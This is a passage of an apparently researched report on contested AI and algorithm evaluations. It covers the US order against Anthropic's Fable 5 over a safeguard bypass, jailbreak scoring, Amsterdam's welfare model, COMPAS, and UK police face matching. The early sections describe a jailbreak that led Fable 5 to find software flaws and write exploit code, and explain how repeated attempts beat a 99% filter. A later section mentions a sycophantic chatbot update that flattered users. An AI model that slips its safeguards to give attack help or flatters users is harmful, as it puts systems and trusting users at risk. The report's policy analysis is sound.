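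A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. The two accounts may not differ much, since Anthropic told officials that the bypass was minor and left the model running until the letter came. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic couldn't have fixed the fault in 90 minutes, because the eventual fix required training a new filter, but it could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while both sides studied the report. The criticism is fair, even though a pause would have conceded the principle that Anthropic was defending.

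### How much did the bypass unlock?

Amazon's researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to point out flaws in software, which its safeguards were meant to block. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement mentioned the flaws but not the code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, mentions the code and includes the company's own comparison with other models. In that comparison, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it names, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. One of the eight is Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from a Chinese intelligence officer.

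This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the finding itself showed a danger, but a weaker one to the worry about Mythos. Results that any model can produce show only the least that the bypass can do, and officials needed to know the most it could do. Somebody could have measured this by picking tasks that only Mythos 5 can finish, applying the same bypass to Fable 5 and counting how many it finished. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but gives no such count. The government has published no test of its own.

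Outside support for Anthropic's account is weaker than it appears. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She thought the researchers had asked for help that every defender needs. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

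### The reversal

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, and it went to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model with the bypass, stayed unavailable for four more days. This order is more consistent with government concern about who had the technology than with concern about a particular jailbreak.

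Before the order ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks risky requests. By its own figures, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Persistent attackers make 99% less impressive than it sounds. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

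$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Anthropic says that any output that gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it monitors for misuse. Still, the fix covers one known technique. The press had reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, but Fable 5 returned without them.

The company also committed to giving government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued existing work.

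Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this opinion. The company would have been reckless to invent it while depending on the department's goodwill, but it could have left out any reservations the researchers had. If the account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

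Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the department, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before the letter went out, and CAISI may have formed its good opinion only afterwards.

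### Was the procedure fair?

The table compares the government's conduct with what Leventhal's rules and ordinary legal practice would lead a company to expect.

| A fair process needs | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Notice** | Anthropic describes a 90-minute deadline. An official describes hours of earlier talks. |
| **Disclosed evidence** | The letter contained no details of the concern. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. |
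| **A chance to reply** | Anthropic argued its case by phone on the Friday, and its technical staff met officials in the following days. |
| **A published standard** | None existed. |
| **Equal treatment** | The order covered one company. |
| **Reasons** | Lutnick cited a military-intelligence risk without explaining it. |
| **Review** | Other agencies did not formally review the order, and no court ruled on it. |

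The government's failure to disclose its evidence did less harm than it might have, at least on the bypass, because Anthropic already had what it believed to be Amazon's report. Anthropic had nothing comparable on foreign military intelligence, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government didn't publish the letter either. The public read it four days later, when Bloomberg obtained a copy.

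On equal treatment, an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the bar set by Mythos. That standard is coherent, but it concerns the ability of the underlying model, so it would have applied to Fable 5 on the day of its release, with or without Amazon's report. Critics asked why an ability that other products shared was dangerous only in Fable 5. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware. He concluded that the government should strengthen computer security instead of policing models, though a regulator could as easily conclude that it should restrict more models.

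Kessler said that letters of this kind don't need the review by other departments that a licence does. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that Commerce sends private letters to individual firms fairly often, mostly about chips for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The only court challenge to reach a judge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada. The company dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case never tested whether the order was legal.

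Four House members from both parties had raised many of the same points with Lutnick on 18 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked twelve questions, including when the government first told Anthropic of its concern, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

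A government that thinks a hostile state may be about to obtain a dangerous tool can't hold a public consultation before acting. Emergency powers usually let officials act at once and hear the other side afterwards. If the threat was what officials believed, this would excuse the rush on the Friday, but not the next 18 days, when the department could have published its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order without helping a hostile state.

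### Objections to the finding and to the process

On 14 June, cybersecurity leaders headed by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. More than 80 people initially signed. SC Media reports that they argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass allowed only secure code review, a defensive task. Both points dispute the finding or its seriousness. Better evidence could answer them, as could the missing count of tasks that only Mythos can do.

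*On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, also objects to the standard. It argues that determined attackers can get past the safeguards of every such model, so a rule demanding perfect resistance could never be applied consistently. AI Village accepts that states may regulate AI companies, but wants them to do it openly and with expert advice. Its statement relies on Anthropic's description of the bypass, so it is not independent support on the technical question.

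The lawyers mostly argued about the government's authority. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not a copy of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power. The provision about military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals.

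Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the order plausibly has a legal basis, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify. He still calls the order a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set up a proper system.

These legal objections would hold even if the bypass were proven catastrophic, or if Anthropic had been wrong about everything else. Stamos would have objected even to a lawful order with a week's notice, because he thought there was nothing dangerous to stop.

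### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's answer to the episode was to propose a common way to grade jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal in *Redeploying Fable 5* has four parts:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
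- discoverability, or how easily someone could learn the technique.

The outline doesn't explain how to combine the four parts, and the method can change the conclusion. Anthropic describes the Amazon bypass as simple to use and easy to find, but useless to anyone with another model. If that is right and each part runs from 0 to 3, the bypass might score 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 3 for each of the others. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds worrying. Multiplying them gives 0, which makes more sense, since a bypass adds no danger if it only lets people do what they already can.

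An official who believed that the bypass gave access to the full capabilities of Mythos would score it 3 on every part, which multiplies to 81. So the two sides could agree on the formula and still reach scores at opposite ends of the scale. They would at least know that they disagreed about the first two parts, which testers can measure. Someone other than the developer would have to measure them, because a company has an incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own models.

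Capability gain also depends on what else is on the market, so an unchanged jailbreak scores lower as rivals release stronger models. This makes sense for measuring how much one product adds to the danger, but a whole industry could grow steadily more dangerous while every jailbreak scored low. Anthropic gives an extreme example of the top grade, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It promises to start countermeasures immediately once it confirms a case in this class, but the outline sets no deadline for milder cases.

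### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and notes that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

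OpenAI's delay was not much shorter than Anthropic's shutdown, but it disrupted customers much less because nobody lost a product they were already using. The delay is also some evidence against the theory that the administration cared only about punishing Anthropic. It doesn't show that OpenAI thought the request was justified, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that firms now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

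The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only, and says it starkly contradicts the executive order. It contradicts the order's spirit more than its text, because the clause against licensing covers only what its own section authorises, and Lutnick used a different law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer its model will care more about Lutnick's letter than about this distinction.

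The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators have written to ask for information about it, according to the Center for American Progress. The executive order called for a classified testing process. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but much less reason to hide the rules on who must submit a model, how long a review may take and how a company can object. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration giving early access to one political party and not the other. Nobody has alleged this, but outsiders could not rule it out.

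The episode may also make companies less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models in-house and tell the government less about possible weaknesses, as Ma reports. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

### What one case can show

Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours but publicly rejected the reasons for it. It later trained a new filter and offered the government early access, but these concessions are little evidence of whether the finding was serious. The company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had lost its best product. A company in that position would have made the same concessions whether the bypass was serious or trivial.

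The reversal reveals no more about the government's view, because Lutnick had reason to settle even if he still thought the model dangerous. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Allies were also losing out. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later.

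The case also doesn't show how much of the anger was at the process and how much at the result, because both were bad for Anthropic. Something Amodei wrote days before the order is unusually good evidence, because he didn't yet know that his own company would be the first target. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But it is easy to support such a power in principle, and nobody knows whether he would have accepted the same order after a week's notice and a full hearing.

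The earlier dispute with the Pentagon probably made any hearing less useful. A White House official told Axios that the dispute was completely unrelated, but Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. According to the same report, officials saw a cybersecurity expert the company had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", which can't have helped them weigh the expert's opinion.

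Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was unlikely to be wrong about the bypass, but in *The Once And Future Fable #2* he cautioned that nobody could be sure until someone verified the technical claims, and that next time the company might be wrong. A company defending a dangerous model could then correctly raise every procedural objection that Anthropic raised.

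## When do users and affected groups reject an evaluation?

Anthropic could answer the government's finding with its own tests, a public statement and outside experts. People who apply for welfare, appear in police photo files or confide in a chatbot usually have none of these. They didn't choose the tests, and they often learn about them after the system is in use. In several well-documented cases where such people rejected a favourable verdict, they accepted most of the measurements but objected to the standard, to the system's purpose, or to being told so late. Testers may mistake these objections for a misunderstanding of the evidence.

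### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications worth investigating. Caseworkers already made these choices, but more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records and visit an applicant's home unannounced, and payments may arrive late during an investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors.

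Amsterdam officials knew that welfare algorithms had a bad record. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal in which an algorithm played a part. The city therefore followed almost all the usual advice on responsible AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Its engineers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not gender or nationality. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

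Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city on welfare, opposed the city's experiment with using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. After three meetings with officials, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment.

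Engineers then ran the model on 11 months of recent applications, and human experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis of the city's data, shows that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

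The engineers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in its training, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished. But in the 2023 pilot, when the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at finding real errors. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project.

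The city's research site gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The *Researchworthiness* page in the city's Algorithm Register marks the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do. That claim seems to be based on tests from before the pilot.

"Biased" and "inconclusive" may both be fair descriptions of the pilot. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Groot Wassink didn't have to decide whether the gap was real, because the city had required certainty that the model did not discriminate, which no pilot of that size could have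 provided.

When the city stopped the project, it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, though it didn't look like one. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

### Was the objection to the test or to the purpose?

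One way to find out is to ask whether a perfect test result would have satisfied the critics. The council's complaint about age concerned the model's design, and the city answered it by removing age as a variable. No test result could have answered the complaint about proportion, because with a fraud rate of 3%, even a model that never made a mistake would have scored 1,000 people to find 30. Only a political decision could have answered the complaint about democratic control, and according to the Pulitzer Center, members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

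Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected mainly to the purpose. He accepted that the city had used every tool the experts recommend, but thought it had used them on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Yet one of the two reasons he gave the city for stopping was that nobody had shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk, an objection that a good pilot could have answered.

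Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right that it would never have approved, since Anke van der Vliet, a member in her seventies who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said that they "distrusted it from the start". But the critics' predictions held up better than the consultants' approval. The council had feared a discriminatory system, and in the end the city could not rule one out. De Zwart had warned that reweighting the data might leave unfairness in places where nobody was looking. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked.

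The argument about proportion is weaker than it looks because a caseworker already read every application. If it is wrong to score 1,000 people to find 30, it isn't obviously better for an official to search all their applications for signs of fraud. Van der Vliet was at least consistent. When reporters asked her about the caseworkers' bias, she said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

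Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. If so, a city that demands certainty before using a fraud-detection model has in effect banned such models, and it would be more honest to debate the ban. Weerts finds it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all.

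The Participation Council no longer exists. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city's official notice, attributes this to an evaluation showing that the arrangement wasn't working properly, and says that a replacement is in preparation. The notice does not link the decision to Smart Check. Still, the council rejected Smart Check, the city went ahead, and the council then ceased to exist, so benefit recipients who remember this have little reason to expect much from the next consultation.

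### How COMPAS could be both fair and biased

The best-known dispute over what counts as fair began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters compared the scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

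Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing whatever a defendant's race. About six in ten of the people with higher-risk scores reoffended, whether they were Black or white. Both sides had their numbers right. Later that year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this could happen, using a formula that links the measures each side preferred:

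$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the measure Northpointe used, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR, the measure ProPublica used, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses.

Suppose the program assesses two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In each group, it misses 40% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

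| | Half the group reoffends | 30% of the group reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffenders** | 500 | 300 |
| **Reoffenders flagged** | 300 | 180 |
| **Non-reoffenders flagged** | 200 | 120 |
| **Share of flagged people who reoffend (PPV)** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR)** | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

The program's flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, but it flags 40% of the people in the first group who do not reoffend, compared with 17% in the second. Removing that difference creates another. Lowering the first group's rate to 17% while keeping the flags 60% reliable would mean missing 74% of that group's reoffenders. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would mean that only 39% of the flags in that group were right. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

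COMPAS was both fair and biased, depending on the definition of fairness. A judge reading a score wants to know how often such scores are right, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be rated high-risk anyway. More testing can't settle which concern should take priority.

More data could still settle whether *p* is right. Courts know who was rearrested, not who committed another crime, and people the police watch more closely get arrested more often. If arrests exaggerated one group's reoffending, a flag in that group would be less reliable than it appeared, and COMPAS might fail Northpointe's test too.

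Amsterdam faced the same conflict. In data on Smart Check's first version, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 26% of the Dutch ones. But when it flagged someone, it was wrong 33% of the time for non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the time for Dutch ones. A critic could have called it biased against either group. The city thought wrongful investigations did the most harm, so it chose to spread them evenly between the groups. That choice is defensible, but the people who were investigated did not make it.

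### What claimants want, and what others think they want

People who depend on a system judge it differently from people who don't, so it matters who makes such choices. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked 987 Americans and 1,462 Britons whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The AI was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

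On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections of welfare claims for each week an AI saved in processing them, and Britons would accept 5 points more. In both countries, welfare claimants were about 6 points less willing than other people to use the AI. When asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 points in Britain, even though the researchers paid the British participants for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers to within a point.

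These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and individual answers varied far more than the group averages did. Their direction is still a problem for anyone who relies on a general poll. Only a fifth of the representative American sample were claimants, so the average mostly reflected people who would never face a wrongful rejection.

When the British participants imagined an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, they still slightly preferred the public servant, averaging 45. Accuracy tests can't address that preference. The researchers also told some participants that they could appeal against a rejection. Those participants believed it, but their preferences hardly changed. The AI was imaginary, though, and an appeal might matter more to someone whose rent depends on the outcome.

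### The police face-matching tests

Everyone in the British dispute over police facial recognition relied on the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which police and the Home Office have paid to test several face-matching systems. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent people.

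The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which London's Metropolitan Police used with live cameras and in other ways. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, false matches were very rare and did not differ significantly by race, age or gender. At 0.58 and 0.56, Black people had more false matches than Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update. The finding that the system was not biased therefore held only if the police kept the threshold high enough.

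A good test result did not win over critics of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in London, although the system also did well in use. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge welcomed independent testing but wanted more work on fairness, transparency and accountability. StopWatch, which campaigns for fair policing, called accuracy just one issue among many. Someone who opposes any police scanning of faces in the street has no reason to change their mind because the scanner works well.

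The next test covered the software behind the Police National Database, which officers use to compare a picture of a suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, among about 180,000 custody photographs. When the right person was in the set, the software nearly always found them. The table shows how often it returned somebody when the right person was not in the set.

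| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| **White women** | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| **Asian men** | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| **Asian women** | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| **Black men** | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| **Black women** | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| **Right person found when present (everyone)** | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women "at certain settings". That is true at the 0.8 setting, but the figure for white women amounts to roughly one false match in 800 searches, so the ratio could easily have been 30 or 300. At 0.7 the ratio is about five, although many more women in both groups are falsely matched. There is no doubt that false matches are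 more frequent for Black women at both settings.

A false match harms the person the software wrongly returns, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV picture. How often this happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrests. With that weighting and a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first, although they made up only about 1% of the arrests in the calculation.

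The police believed the finding but acted on it for only about a month. Wilding and Boffey's documents show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed the order, while acknowledging in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

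The drop from 56% to 14% is much larger than the laboratory results would lead us to expect if most of the lost matches had been correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the right people. Either many of the lost leads were innocent people, or the software performs much worse on blurry CCTV pictures than on the laboratory's mostly good photographs, and probably both are true. The police needed to know how much each contributed, and could have found out by checking what had happened with a sample of the old matches.

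The public learned of all this in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but the summary also said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that means a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which is where the large gaps appear, so for Black women the "limited set of circumstances" may be ordinary use.

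Regulators mostly objected to the secrecy. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, complained through their association that officials had not told the affected communities either. They said the absence of any known case of harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC (2025)).

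The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter. The human checks are a safeguard, but the laboratory didn't test them, so nobody has measured how many false matches they catch. Cognitec, which makes the software, told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased, but this is a weaker defence of the police, who still use the old version, than of the company.

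### Users who wanted the riskier chatbot

Chatbot users have instead defended a product that its maker wanted to restrict. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a more cautious model in September, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Customers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the replies change partway through a conversation. They complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children and hadn't told them about the switch.

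OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and protests resumed. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the decision was not purely about safety. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

The users knew how much the model helped them, which the safety tests did not measure. A test that counts harmful replies but ignores the comfort a product gives lonely people is an incomplete basis for deciding whether to withdraw it. But users' experience is poor evidence about rare harm, because most users never see it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. At 800 million users a week, that would be 1.2 million people.

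People may also like a chatbot because it flatters them, as the early users of OpenAI's sycophantic update did. A user's claim that GPT-4o did no harm therefore deserves less weight than the same user's account of what it was good for.

The complaint about secret switching is separate and was the easiest to address. OpenAI could have shown a notice whenever it changed the model, with almost no loss of safety. Some customers would still have complained that the filter caught harmless conversations, as others later did about Fable 5's safeguards, but OpenAI could have checked this by counting how often it happened.

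### Asking the public about a tool for social workers

*How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, by the British research foundation Nesta, describes 18 small-group sessions in autumn 2025 about Magic Notes, an AI tool that records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to correct. The 137 participants, 36 of whom were receiving social care, learned how the tool worked and discussed its benefits and risks before voting.

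Only 13% of the 101 participants from the general public were satisfied with the current social care process, and 74% thought that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. These are ratings of different things, social care and the tool, so comparing them doesn't show a change in support. Nesta's press release set the two figures close together, and the news site TechRound presented them as before and after, adding that support "rose as people understood how the system worked". Someone who is dissatisfied with social care might welcome the tool for that reason, or might want the money spent on more staff, as some participants did.

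On the one question Nesta asked both before and after the sessions, the share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58%, a gain of 12 points (about 16 people) rather than 61. There was no comparison group, and participants may have answered more generously after a session with friendly organisers. They were also less concerned about particular risks with Magic Notes than with AI in general, though people might fear any specific note-taking program less than AI as a whole.

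Nesta found that 83% of the general public and 75% of care recipients felt positive about the tool, and it found no statistically significant differences between the groups. But with only 36 care recipients, a gap on that question would have needed to reach about 16 points to be significant. The 6-point gap that Dong and colleagues found between welfare claimants and others would not have been statistically significant in a sample this small. In the discussions, care recipients raised different points. They were more likely to mention errors in social workers' existing notes, and they wanted to help test the tool and check its summaries.

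Participants were broadly favourable, but with conditions. 89% chose human oversight as one of the most important safeguards on offer, and several groups wanted spot checks because overworked social workers might stop reading the summaries. Nesta treats the public's approval as limited in the same way, so the tool would need a new assessment if its developer, Beam, removed the human check or let it recommend who should get care. This is a sensible rule, because people who accept a tool that takes notes haven't agreed to one that makes judgements about people. Smart Check helped decide whom to investigate, which is much closer to making such judgements, so the warmer reception for Magic Notes doesn't show that Nesta's method would have won over Amsterdam's council.

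Almost everyone (97%) thought the sessions were a good way to involve the public, but several groups said the sessions should have happened earlier. More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. Beam welcomed all the recommendations, including more training and more involvement of care recipients, and said it was already working on many of them. None of the recommendations would have required Beam to stop. Amsterdam's benefit recipients advised the city to drop its project more than a year before the pilot, early enough for the city to do so.

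## Which formal procedures could settle a disputed finding?

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could object to Smart Check, but the city that wanted the model also decided whether to go ahead. Anthropic could phone the White House but never learned why officials thought Fable 5 would help foreign military intelligence. Medicine, farming and aviation have spent decades building procedures for such disputes. Their record suggests that a procedure can usually settle who must act on a finding but less often convinces the losing side that the finding is right.

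### The parts of a procedure

A formal procedure can have up to eight parts:

- a standard fixed beforehand, which states what result would count as a failure;
- notice, so that the people concerned know that a case is open and what it is about;
- disclosed evidence, including the test conditions, so that the other side can look for mistakes;
- a right of reply before the decision;
- an independent decider, who neither produced the finding nor gains from the outcome;
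- written reasons that deal with the objections;
- a retest, by another team or after a fix;
- an appeal to a body that can overturn the decision.

Disclosure, reply and retesting help catch errors, which makes a finding more likely to be true. Notice and appeal mostly protect whoever stands to lose from the finding. Most real procedures give these rights to the company whose product is being evaluated, and few give them to the people it is used on.

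### A court for facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought governments muddled facts and policy when they asked scientists for advice. In 1967 he proposed an institution that would rule on the scientific facts in a dispute and leave the policy to politicians. A task force he chaired for the Ford administration worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976.

In Kantrowitz's proposed science court, an expert case manager would argue for each side. The two managers would exchange lists of factual claims and accept or challenge each one, and the court would publish the claims they agreed on. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would then hear the contested claims, allow cross-examination and publish a ruling on each without recommending any policy. The court would use an adversarial method to find the truth, although Thibaut and Walker thought an inquisitorial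 one would do this better.

The government never held a science court. Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that people who fight over a nuclear power plant mostly disagree about values, and that a ruling on the facts would carry too much weight in the political argument. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted it to consider more than the line's effects on health, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

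Some AI disputes would suit a science court better than the power line did. The argument over Amazon's bypass depended partly on how many Mythos-only tasks it unlocked, and nobody published that count. In a science court, the two case managers could have chosen the tasks together, and the judges could have watched the test. Such a panel could also supply the measurements for the jailbreak severity score that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. But the farmers' objection would apply again once the argument moved to who should have access to such a model.

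### When the agency overrules its experts

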